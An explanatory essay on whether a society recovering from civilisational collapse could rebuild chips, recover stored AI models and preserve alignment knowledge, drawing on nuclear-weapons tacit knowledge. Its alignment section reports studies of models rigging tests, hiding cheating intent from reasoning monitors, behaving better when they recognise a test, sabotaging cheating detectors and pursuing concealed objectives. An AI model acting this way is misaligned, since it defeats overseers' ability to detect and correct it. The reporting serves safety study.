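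The science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that keeping up today's technology takes at least 100 million people, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. His upper bound, in *The True Complexity of Civilization* (2011), is about one billion. He reasons that even a specialty that needs only 500 people must train 20 new ones every year, and train their future teachers too. Chip-making has many such specialties, and the industry will need 300,000 engineers by 2030, according to Missouri S&T's *The push to restore semiconductor manufacturing faces a labor crisis*.

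These are rough guesses about all of modern technology, including civil aviation, so making the chips of 1971 would take fewer people. Even if 99.9% of people died, the population could pass 100 million within three centuries by growing 1% a year, though at preindustrial growth rates this would take millennia.

The people would also have to trade. Aidan O'Gara, in a reply to MichaelA, observed that modern manufacturers take materials from one country, assemble them in a second and sell in a third, and that they could not do this if ships and planes lacked fuel or maintenance. A hundred million people in a dozen isolated regions would be in a much worse position than the same number in one market.

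### How much computing would AI take?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer in 2008, which did 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have needed about 634 years to do them.

That calculation assumes the methods of the time. AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. An older estimate linked to Epoch AI is that the computing needed for language models falls about threefold each year. Four years at that rate would cut it to 1/81 of the original amount.

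| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train GPT-4 | Time with four more years of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1945 | 5,000 | about 130 trillion years | about 1.6 trillion years |
| Fastest of 1997 | 1 trillion (1 teraflop) | about 634,000 years | about 7,800 years |
| Fastest of 2008 | 1,000 trillion (1 petaflop) | about 634 years | about 8 years |
| Fastest of 2022 | 1 million trillion (1 exaflop) | about 0.6 years | about 3 days |

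A society that remembered those methods could therefore train a system like GPT-4 in about eight years on one machine like the fastest supercomputer of 2008, or in under a year on ten of them. The fastest supercomputers became a thousand times faster between 2008 and 2022. At that pace, the 81-fold gain from four years of remembered methods equals about nine years of hardware progress. The danger could then arrive while the society's chips were still well behind those used the first time.

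The size of the shortcut depends heavily on the yearly gain. A twofold yearly gain would cut the 634 years only to about 40, while a fivefold gain would cut them to about one. Some methods help mainly on very large machines, so the gain on weak hardware would probably be smaller. Real training runs also use only part of a machine's top speed, although AI can make up some of the loss by using less exact arithmetic than these speed ratings assume.

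GPT-4 is only a point of comparison here, and an AI system able to take control from people would have to be far more capable. If training such a system took a hundred times as much computing as GPT-4, an exaflop machine would need about 63 years with the methods of 2023, or about nine months with methods 81 times more efficient. Even an improvement of that size would not make the machines of 1997 sufficient, so a society would still have to rebuild most of the chip industry first.

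### What would the AI learn from?

Language models learn by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of writing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about 11 trillion words, or 110 million books of 100,000 words each, compared with the roughly 130 million different books that Google estimated in 2010 had ever been published. Most of the text used to train today's models comes from the web, and a recovered society might have none of that text.

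Earlier models needed less text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, equivalent to a little over two million books. A large university library holds about that many, so a society that still had its libraries, or had filled new ones, could collect this much text by scanning them. To collect much more, it would need a web of its own. Ours took billions of people about thirty years to write, and a society of five hundred million would produce text more slowly.

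A recovered society could have fast enough computers and good methods but too little text to train advanced AI. The shortage of text would delay the danger, while remembered methods would bring it forward, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger. Developers could partly make up for the shortage by training on the same text several times. They could also train a model on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers without a person having to write them.

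Humans learn from far fewer words. A child who hears ten million words a year has heard 200 million by age 20, about 50,000 times fewer than Llama 3 was trained on. Children also learn from what they see and do, and evolution may have built much of the necessary structure into the brain. Still, their example suggests that a clever enough training method could work without a vast written record, though nobody knows whether a recovered society would find one.

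### Are there other routes to advanced AI?

Brain emulation, which would copy the wiring of a human brain into software, is one alternative that would not need a written record. But *Slowing Moore's Law* treats enormous computing power as its main requirement, and so proposes that governments could delay it by regulating chip factories. Evolving intelligence in simulation would probably take even more computing power.

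Learning by trial and error in simulated worlds looks more practical for a society short of text. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone and beat the strongest existing programs. However, its training used thousands of specialised chips, and games are much simpler than the real world. A society with good chips and little text might put more effort into this approach than today's companies have.

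Writing rules by hand is the route to AI that needs the least computing power and data. Researchers relied on it for much of the time between the 1950s and the 1980s, but their programs worked only within narrow subjects. All the other routes need large numbers of fast chips, so a society that could not make chips would almost certainly not make advanced AI.

### Could progress stop at the level of 1950?

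A society at that level would have power grids, antibiotics, cars and a few room-sized computers. It might stay there a long time if its population were small, its regions traded little, or scarce coal and ores kept it poor. It might also choose not to build AI. But progress would stop for good only if at least one of these obstacles held everywhere for as long as humanity lasted.

History suggests that the requirements for developing computers are fairly modest. The United States had fewer than 180 million people when Kilby and Noyce filed their patents for the integrated circuit, although it drew on science and trade from much of the world. Any world that had rebuilt mass production would probably have several hundred million people, and businesses and armies that needed calculations done.

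Falling birth rates are the most plausible cause of a permanent stall. They have dropped below replacement level in most rich countries, and a recovered world might also grow rich and then shrink in population, leaving fewer specialists in each generation. But groups that kept having many children would make up a growing share of the population, so the decline would probably end. A pause of several centuries therefore seems more plausible than a permanent one.

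A pause of centuries at the technology of 1950 would not be safe, because that technology includes nuclear weapons. The society could collapse again, and its survivors could return to farming before anyone had built advanced AI.

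## Which records, machines and trained models would outlast a collapse?

Records on good paper would outlast a collapse by centuries, but most computer files would become unreadable within decades unless people kept copying them. Whether files survive affects how soon a rebuilt society would face AI risk again, because one could contain a finished AI model. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, can run it on a large enough computer without repeating the training.

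### A library and a model

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, is about that size. Printed on paper with one character per byte and 3,000 characters per page, it would fill about 330 million pages. The double-sided sheets would make a stack about 17 kilometres high, and a scanner reading one page a second would need more than ten years to turn them back into a file.

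A technical library of 10,000 pages takes up about 30 megabytes, 33,000 times less than a one-terabyte model. One commenter on MacAskill's draft guessed that the most important ideas behind AI algorithms would fit in a small book, if readers were willing to work hard to apply them. Paper could therefore preserve the methods for building AI but not a large model, since even a small model with a billion weights would take 330,000 pages.

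### Flash drives, hard disks, tape and optical discs

Phones and solid-state drives use flash memory, which stores data as electric charge. The charge leaks out through defects in the insulation. In the newer chips that stack memory cells in layers, some charge is lost within hours of writing, according to *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025). JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, requires drives for company servers to keep data for only three months without power at 40°C. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* therefore advises customers to run a stored system for at least two weeks after every two months off. The minimum for home computers is a year at 30°C, according to AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention*.

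These minimums apply to drives that have reached the maker's write limit, so a nearly new drive in a cool room would last longer. MacAskill expects consumer drives to start losing data after a few years. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note on data retention explains that a drive can refresh its cells only while it has power. A phone buried with a library on it would therefore be a poor archive. Reading a flash drive also takes a working control chip inside the drive and a computer with the right connector.

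Hard disks store data as magnetised spots on spinning platters. These spots fade much more slowly, but the drives' motors and electronics are more likely to fail. According to the recording-industry magazine Mix (2024), Iron Mountain, which stores archives for record labels and film studios, found that about one-fifth of the 1990s drives its clients asked it to work on were unreadable. If one-fifth failed every 30 years, just under half would still work after a century and about a tenth after three centuries. Actual losses would probably be higher, because motors fail faster as they age and most drives are not kept in climate-controlled vaults. Even so, if thousands of people had copies of a file, some copies might last a century.

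Magnetic tape lasts up to 30 years in the recommended conditions, according to the manufacturer HPE. A cartridge of the latest type, LTO-10, holds 30 terabytes, enough for thirty models the size of Kimi K2. But IBM warns that LTO-10 drives cannot read cartridges from either of the two previous generations. Survivors would need a drive of the right generation and the software that lets a computer control it.

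Optical discs vary the most in lifespan. Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-rays last from a couple of years to more than 200, according to the Canadian Conservation Institute's *Longevity of Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-rays*. The makers of one write-once disc claim it lasts 1,000 years. A disc player needs a laser, a motor, a light sensor and electronics, all roughly 1980 technology. A society might regain that technology well before it could build a modern hard drive, though by then most discs would probably be useless. The Government of Canada's *Electronic media collections care for small museums and archives* describes survival rates for tapes and discs as unpredictable because they depend on storage conditions and product quality.

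### Paper, film, metal, glass and DNA

Acid-free paper can last 500 years or more if it stays dry, and anyone who knows the language can read it without equipment. But much of the paper made between about 1850 and the 1980s contains acid and turns brittle within a century or so. Microfilm, which holds tiny photographs of pages, lasts for centuries in good conditions and can be read with only a strong lens and daylight.

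Archival film can also hold digital data. GitHub, the largest host of software code, keeps a copy of its public projects in a disused coal mine on the Arctic island group of Svalbard. This Arctic Code Vault holds 21 terabytes of code on 186 reels of film, according to GitHub (2020). The film is rated to last 500 years under an international standard, and simulated ageing tests suggest it would last twice as long, according to GitHub's *Our Approach*. Most of the data is in QR codes, the square patterns that phones scan, so reading it takes a scanner and a computer. Each reel also carries a plain-text guide to decoding the rest.

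A recovered society would find plenty of software in GitHub's code vault but no modern AI model. GitHub copied the code in February 2020, months before GPT-3 came out, and left out non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes except in projects with at least 250 stars, as Boing Boing's *Code Vault* (2021) explains. The vault also holds a selection of works on computers, chips and even preindustrial technology, along with the text of Wikipedia in five languages, according to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*.

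Etched metal suits text better than software. The Long Now Foundation has put about 13,000 pages on a hand-sized nickel disk that can be read with just a good microscope. The disk's surface scratches easily, so it needs a case, according to *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium* (2013), which proposes a tougher disk of tungsten and silicon nitride, with some of the data large enough to read by eye or with an ordinary microscope.

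Glass may be the best medium for storing a large model. Microsoft researchers use very short laser pulses to write data in hundreds of layers inside a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. One plate holds 4.8 terabytes, according to *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*. Nature Asia quotes an estimate that this equals about two million printed books. The team also wrote data in the cheaper glass used in oven doors. Ageing tests suggest that this data would last at least 10,000 years, according to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology*.

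Reading the glass plate requires a microscope with a camera and a machine-learning program to turn the images back into data, so a society would need good computers to recover anything from it. Very few such plates exist, because the project ended in 2025 without a commercial product. Black (2026) writes in *Project Silica* that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to selling the system.

DNA can last longer still. Scientists have read DNA from a mammoth tooth that spent more than a million years in Siberian permafrost, according to *Information-Theoretic Foundations of DNA Data Storage* (2022). In principle, five billionths of a gram could hold a terabyte. But no demonstration has yet stored that much, according to *An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems* (2026), which assumes a more cautious lifetime of 1,000 years. To read the data, people would need a sequencing machine,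 pure chemicals and a computer to put the fragments in order.

The table gives the space that the library and the model would take up on several of these media.

| Medium | 10,000-page library (30 megabytes) | Trillion-weight model (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 10,000 pages | about 330 million pages |
| Nickel disk of 13,000 pages | one disk | about 26,000 disks |
| CD | one disc | about 1,400 discs |
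| Archival film, at the Arctic vault's density | about 30 centimetres | about nine reels |
| LTO-10 tape | a millionth of a cartridge | a thirtieth of a cartridge |
| Microsoft's 4.8-terabyte glass plate | a tiny part of one plate | about a fifth of a plate |

### Why old computers stop working

A file is no use without a machine to run it, and machines deteriorate even in storage. A common type of capacitor, a part that steadies the electricity supply, contains a liquid that slowly dries out. Solder joints crack as circuit boards warm and cool, and damp corrodes the metal. Chips wear mainly while running, so unused spares would last longer. But many computers keep their start-up instructions in flash memory, which gradually loses data, so a board with no visible damage might still fail to start.

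Old weights also need several kinds of software to run. An operating system has to start the computer, drivers have to control its AI chips, and other programs have to turn the weights into calculations the chips can do. Programmers write each of these for particular versions of the others, and some commercial software will not run until it has checked a licence over the internet. Iron Mountain's staff already face a mild form of this problem. To open a music session from 1995, they have to update the session file and often repair the add-on programs.

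MacAskill concludes that a future civilisation has very little chance of turning an old AI system back on without first reinventing much of the chip and computer industry. GitHub is more hopeful about hardware and can imagine a future in which working computers exist but most of their software is gone. The computers it has in mind include older machines whose programs are built permanently into their chips. Those machines are far too weak to run a large modern model, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

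MacAskill's argument leaves open what happens once people have rebuilt computers. Weights are a list of numbers, and the instructions for using them are short enough to print. Engineers could therefore write software to run them on new machines, without our drivers or chips, but they could not recreate the numbers themselves.

Running a model also takes far less computing than training one. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or about two trillion for a trillion-weight model. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, ASCI Red, did about a trillion operations a second and had 1.2 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the weights. It could have produced a token every two seconds at best, but training GPT-4 on it would have taken some 634,000 years. Many recent models, including Kimi K2, use only a small part of their weights for each token and would run faster.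 A society with the chips of 1997 and a surviving copy of the weights could therefore use a model decades before it could train one like it.

### Would anyone keep the weights?

One commenter thought MacAskill was too gloomy about digital storage because files are so easy to copy. A file can move from device to device indefinitely and exist on many at once, much as genes outlive the people who carry them. *App note SSD Data retention*, from the drive maker Solidigm, supports part of this argument, since data on flash lasts indefinitely if the owner rewrites it within the drive's retention period.

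But people need devices to copy files to. If a drive lasts 30 years, a file needs ten successful moves to last three centuries. One group of keepers would have about a 35% chance of completing all ten if each move had a 90% chance of success, and about a 90% chance if each had a 99% chance. Having many groups would help with carelessness and fires, but not once the last old drives wore out and nobody could make new ones. The commenter accepts that the severity of the setback is the key consideration, and would expect the argument to fail if people could no longer make the tools for copying.

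Another commenter expected survivors to try hard to save the weights of a superintelligent system, and thought they would very likely succeed. For the first couple of decades, they could still run it on existing machines and ask it for advice. They might move the weights from flash to hard disks, then to something longer-lasting, while the system worked out the minimum equipment needed to keep a few copies running. This is the most persuasive reply if the collapse comes after people have built such systems. Survivors would still need parts to repair the servers, but they could take them from the many dead ones.

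A pandemic would leave disks, servers and power stations intact, whereas a nuclear war could destroy many of them. One commenter pointed out that robots don't catch diseases or depend on farming, and that a few AI systems could hold practical expertise in nearly every field. If enough of these machines kept working, there might be no long technological setback, so they might also make a collapse less likely.

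Matt Putz, who also commented on the draft, argued that a new society would have strong economic reasons to recover our records, because knowing which technologies are promising at a given time is worth a lot of money. Many of today's richest people saw early that software, online shopping or AI would matter. Investors and scientists could use an old archive to decide where to look, and Putz thinks this incentive could lead people to overcome substantial difficulties, such as deciphering old hard drives. He is more optimistic than MacAskill about how much would survive, but has no firm view overall.

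Iron Mountain's experience supports Putz's point about motives. Record companies mostly pay to recover old recordings when they have something to sell, and Iron Mountain has built equipment that can power up and read almost any storage medium. But after a collapse, a society would not fund such work until it was already rich and technically advanced. If that took a century, searchers might still find readable hard disks, but after 500 years they would be left mainly with film, metal, glass and good paper, and paper cannot hold a large model.

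A recovering civilisation would also have to know where to look. Robert Koszela, now at Iron Mountain, recalls that when he worked for the record company Universal, many drives arrived in unlabelled cases, and staff had to open the files to see what was on them. GitHub worries that people may not know or care enough to use its vault, so it put the reels in a decorated steel case weighing 1.4 tonnes.

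The spread of openly released weights makes it more likely that a trained model would survive a collapse. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, so models close to the best are now stored on many privately owned disks in many countries. Closed models exist in fewer copies, which their makers guard on their own servers. A recovered society would therefore be more likely to find an open model than a closed one. But unless someone had put the open weights on film or glass, most copies would have the same short lifetime.

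### What a recovered model would do

A surviving model could help a recovering society develop advanced AI sooner. Engineers could use it to write software, check chip designs and explain methods that their books described only briefly. It could also write training text for new models, which would be scarce in a society without its own web. This text would contain errors and omit everything since the collapse, but it would give developers much more to train on than their libraries could.

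A model would be most useful as a teacher soon after the collapse, when survivors would have the least expertise. Small open models already run on laptops, so a village with a solar panel could ask one how to treat cholera or smelt copper for as long as the laptop lasted. Its answers could be wrong, and people who had lost their doctors and engineers would struggle to notice. Printed manuals would be safer for the most important tasks. Once the laptops had failed, nobody could learn from a surviving model file until they had working computers again.

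The greater danger would come when a society could run a powerful model but didn't know how its makers had trained it or why it behaved as it did. People today have gone through several generations of weaker models and seen some of the ways they fail. A society that loaded old weights onto its first large computers would skip that experience. If the weights came from a civilisation that had already built superintelligence, the society's first advanced AI might be too capable for its researchers to control.

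Whoever held the weights could also train the model further and remove limits its makers had added, such as a refusal to help design weapons. Several rival states might recover copies of the same model, and each would have a reason to use it before the others did. A model that had reliably followed its makers' intentions might help a new society control later systems, but its new users would have to work out whether it was that kind of model. How well they could do so would depend on what they knew about alignment.

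## Would a recovered society know how to align AI?

A recovered society would probably have some of today's written knowledge about alignment but little of the skill needed to apply it. Today's researchers can't align systems far more capable than people, so even a perfect record of their work would not solve the problem.

MacAskill describes two extremes. In the hopeful one, survivors pass on a fairly complete account of how to align advanced AI, and perhaps copies of aligned systems, so developing it again is still dangerous but much easier. In the other, the code, the trained models and the researchers' skills are all lost, and people face similar difficulties on a poorer planet. He thinks the outcome would be closer to total loss unless people act before the collapse.

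### A small field

Most alignment research exists as computer files, few of which would outlast a long collapse. MacAskill worries as much about losing the researchers. They know which training tricks worked in practice, how to interpret a model's confusing behaviour, and what failed and why, but they haven't written all of this down.

Hundreds of millions of people farm, so a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of humanity at random would still leave hundreds of thousands of farmers. If 2,000 people worked on alignment, the same catastrophe would leave about two of them. A nuclear war might leave none, because many of them work in a few large cities.

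Even survivors lucky enough to have alignment skills would struggle to preserve them. They would soon have no large models to practise on, and would have to pass the skills down through successive generations for a century or more. Their apprentices would have nothing to observe, whereas an apprentice farmer can learn from watching a crop fail.

The more routine part of the field is safer, since thousands of engineers have trained models to follow instructions, and textbooks explain how.

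### What bomb designers could not write down

Nuclear weapons are a good test of how much unwritten skill matters. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that if design stopped and nobody learned from the last designers, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted it again would be closer to reinventing it than copying it.

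Their main evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the original task. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By April 1943 the idea of the bomb was clear enough for a physicist to teach it to new recruits in five lectures. Yet by 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. They had to learn to shape uranium and to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the planned design, so they had to develop another.

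Copying was also slow. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), that part of the Soviet delay came from having to make plutonium in a country wrecked by war.

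According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Livermore's designers had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. This isn't a clean comparison, because they were trying new designs and materials. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer.

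That conclusion is less reassuring for AI, because a society that lost control of its first very capable system might not get another attempt, as a weapons laboratory can after two failed tests.

Tacit knowledge can also be built into a machine. Biologists once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, but now they buy equipment that does it. Software similarly lets engineers apply some standard alignment methods without understanding them well. The methods are more widely used as a result, but they would be easier to lose in a collapse, because people who depended on the software might not be able to rebuild it.

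### The lost recipe for Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s for the W76, a submarine warhead, and later closed the plant. In 2000 the government began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained.

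Staff reconstructed the process from the old records and built a new plant, but in March 2007 they found problems with the final batches. The new Fogbank lacked an impurity that the old process had left in and the warhead needed, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which cites an article in a Los Alamos journal. The agency finished its first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late, after spending $69 million on the problem.

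Lost skill was only part of the cause. GAO also found that the agency had opened the new plant about a year late because of an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and had paused work at the pilot plant to pay for other projects. The agency had also dropped the idea of a substitute material, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the audit as blaming poor management at least as much as the lack of trained staff. In *Curating the Stockpile*, the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico argued that the episode showed restarting production only needed some emphasis.

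Even so, it took eight years in a rich country with working laboratories, some records and old warheads to study. A society recovering from a collapse would have much less to work with.

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado is a more hopeful case. Its workers made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads and documented every process in detail. The plant has closed, but its records still help weapons scientists make decisions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). Good records can therefore preserve a lot of knowledge if people make them while the experts are still at work. Alignment falls between the two cases. Its researchers publish widely, but they tend to report what worked and leave out failed attempts, and companies keep many details of their training private.

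### What there is to lose in 2026

The best-established alignment method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points for A gives about 88%. Finally, the developers train the main model to produce answers that score highly. The method works well on language models. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

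Its weakness is that the score only approximates what people want, so a model can learn to earn a high score without doing the task (*reward hacking*), for example by rigging the tests meant to check its code. People also cannot reliably compare answers they don't understand, so the method gets weaker as models become more capable than the people judging them.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to catch cheating. In 2025 OpenAI used one model to monitor the reasoning of another that was learning to program. This caught far more cheating than monitoring actions alone. But when the researchers penalised the programming model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often kept cheating without writing the intention down.

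In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce deception by training models to read and apply written rules against acting covertly. In tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

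Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation but not in many longer tasks it carried out by itself. One fix that worked was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but it mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour. Someone rebuilding the method from general principles would be unlikely to guess this fix, much as Fogbank's new makers did not guess that they needed the impurity.

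Researchers can also look for hidden aims inside a model. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed.

More capable models have since replaced the ones in these experiments. As of late 2026, nobody has shown that any of these methods would work on a system much more capable than the people overseeing it. An archive made today would therefore describe partial methods and known failures, but no complete solution.

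### Would it fit in a small book?

The commenter who thought the key ideas behind AI algorithms would fit in a small book also found it hard to imagine a society failing because it lacked our insights, assuming recovery took less than a century. Much of the alignment knowledge described above would also fit in a small book. The scoring formula takes one line, and one sentence is enough to warn that punishing a model for revealing its plans can teach it to hide them.

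Warnings may be the most useful part of any surviving written record, because they are short and painful to learn by experience. But a book could not convey the judgement needed to notice that a new model is cheating in a way nobody has described. Nuclear bomb designers similarly relied on experience to judge design changes. MacKenzie reports that their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, yet they counted a prediction as good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Even at the height of the Cold War, only about 50 Americans had that judgement, and training one took around ten years, according to Dennis.

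The book's advice might also work poorly on the new systems. If their makers had too little text and so trained them mainly in simulated worlds, the systems might not write out their reasoning in any language, so nobody could read it for signs of cheating.

Making the archive would be cheap. MacAskill thinks printing the main papers and storing them safely could do a lot of good for very little money. Others have proposed sending backup copies to people around the world to hide or bury, and carving a summary in stone. At a gravestone mason's price of about $10 a letter, carving a 10,000-character summary would cost around $100,000.

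### Finding the methods again

A society that had lost its knowledge of how to align AI might rediscover it. One commenter on MacAskill's draft distinguished the chance of keeping this knowledge from the chance of rediscovering it, and argued that rediscovery could be quite likely. Some of today's alignment methods closely resemble the methods that make AI capable. Reinforcement learning, for instance, is used both to make models better at mathematics and to make them follow instructions. Engineers who had worked out one use would probably soon try the other.

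A recovered society would also have a commercial reason to try to align AI. After its initial training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions, and few people would pay for that. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published the modern form of learning from human feedback in 2017, partly out of concern for safety, and five years later it helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

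The chance that a society has the knowledge when it needs it is *k* + (1 − *k*)*d*, where *k* is the chance that the knowledge survives and *d* is the chance that people rediscover it in time if it doesn't. If a good archive raised *k* from 10% to 30%, the total would rise only from 82% to 86% if *d* is 80%, but from 28% to 44% if *d* is 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an archive is worth most for knowledge that people would be unlikely to rediscover.

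A recovered society would probably have less commercial reason to rediscover ways to detect deception and look inside models than ways to make AI follow instructions. A company loses customers quickly if its chatbot ignores instructions, but it may lose none if the chatbot behaves well only when it recognises a test. The argument that alignment methods would be rediscovered is therefore convincing for those that make AI pleasant and useful, but much weaker for those that would matter most with a system able to deceive its makers.

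### Keeping only the knowledge of how to build it

Another commenter objected that losing all knowledge of AI would be less dangerous than remembering how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. Survivors would then reach dangerous AI sooner and on weaker machines, with less time to find out what goes wrong. On this view, the balance between the two kinds of knowledge matters more than how much of either survives.

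Knowledge of how to build AI is in some ways more likely to survive a collapse than knowledge of how to align it, because more people have it and it appears in more textbooks and software. But companies often publish their safety research while keeping their best training methods secret, so a library might preserve the safety work better. A surviving copy of a powerful open model would help a recovering society build AI more than it would help them align it.

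The same commenter then wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might be a good thing after all. Researchers need models to study, and a society that already knew the methods could build small ones early. If chips were the main limit, its models would improve only as fast as its chips did, so researchers would have years to study each generation. A society that had forgotten the methods might fill its data centres with fast chips for other purposes before it rediscovered how to build AI, and its models could then improve enormously within a few years. This argument depends on people using the extra time for safety research, and a society that was racing to build AI might not.

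Some people have proposed refuges where alignment researchers could keep working after a collapse, supported by farms that produced a surplus. Alignment theory would then advance while nobody could build large models. But the results described above came from experiments on trained models, and the refuges could not run such experiments once their computers had failed.

### If the collapse comes after alignment is solved

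All of this assumes a collapse soon, when the archive would contain only partial methods. If people had already learned to align superintelligence, survivors could inherit a method that had worked. They would also know that a solution existed, so the search was worth continuing. But alignment is unlikely to be solved in one step, and MacAskill accepts that a collapse when people had solved half of the problem would still be a serious setback.

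A complete alignment method might also be hard to pass on. AI systems may do much of the research behind it, and their account could be too long or technical for people to check without similar systems. The method might rely on AI models to supervise other models, and the new society would have to build and align the supervising models first. Its engineers would also apply the instructions to unfamiliar machines, with no one to tell them which small details mattered.

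## Would a recovered society be more careful with AI?

People in a recovered society would know that an earlier civilisation had collapsed, and might know that it had built advanced AI or come close. That could make them more careful. But fear of a disaster tends to fade within a couple of generations, and people who read about the danger of AI would also read that it was profitable. MacAskill expects developing AI to be riskier the second time, mainly because he thinks present society is on track to handle it unusually well.

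### Reasons to expect more caution

Survivors of a disaster that killed billions would have good reason to fear powerful technology, and they might restrict it by law. They could also study how earlier institutions had failed. One commenter on MacAskill's draft argued that rebuilding would free people from the incentives that keep bad arrangements in place today. A new world council, for example, would not have to give five countries a veto, as the UN Security Council does.

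Large disasters have sometimes loosened old institutions. The Black Death killed 30% to 60% of Europeans between 1346 and 1350, and surviving peasants in western Europe could demand higher wages and leave their lords' land. A reader made this point in response to GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), where Nick Beckstead of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy argued that a catastrophe could stall or reverse social progress. Beckstead replied that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it is poor evidence about whether a similar loss would interrupt that progress now. The effects also differed by region, as lords in much of eastern Europe tightened serfdom over the following centuries.

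Matt Putz thinks it would be obvious very early on that the previous civilisation had reached something like AGI, even if historians never recovered its methods. He thinks this would radically change how people governed AI and plausibly make the problem easier. The first time, politicians could dismiss the danger as science fiction until AI systems were already writing software. In a recovered society, they would know from the start that such systems were possible, and could agree on inspections before any company stood to lose billions from them.

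A collapse might also give people more time to prepare. If it set industry back further than science and government, society would be more mature when it reached AI. Beckstead rejected this argument because he thinks people can do little to prepare for AI decades ahead, when they don't yet know what work will be needed, and that the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters more. A reader objected that extra time might improve those people and institutions. Beckstead accepted that it might, but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than it slowed social progress.

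### Reasons to expect less

MacAskill expects a rerun to be riskier, partly because government would be worse and survivors would inherit dangerous technology without the safety practices developed around it. A small state might find an old manual for training AI models but have no inspectors, no independent researchers and no courts able to stop a reckless company. It would also be poorer, so it would have less to spend on tests that bring in no money. Beckstead thinks the risk of misaligned superintelligence would be significantly higher if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

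A recovered world might also contain many rival states, and one that pressed ahead with advanced AI could endanger all the others. If ten states could build it and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten held back would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A treaty could make restraint more common, but a state that expected its rivals to cheat would have a reason to cheat first.

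Investors would also be more eager, because they would know from old records that AI had been profitable, and Putz expects that they might invest in it earlier. He sees a possible benefit, because faster growth leaves more wealth to share and might make rivals less hostile. He also sees a danger, since AI progress is already alarmingly fast and could be faster still if everyone knew the reward.

The evidence that Putz expects to make people careful would therefore also make them want to build AI. Which effect was stronger would depend a lot on what caused the collapse.

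### What lesson would survivors draw?

People tend to learn narrow lessons from disasters. Beckstead points out that people often cite the 1918 influenza pandemic when they argue for better defences against disease, but the pandemic did much less to make people worry about nuclear weapons. Survivors of an engineered pandemic would probably regulate laboratories, and survivors of a nuclear war would probably try to limit warheads, but neither disaster would give them a direct reason to fear that people could lose control of AI.

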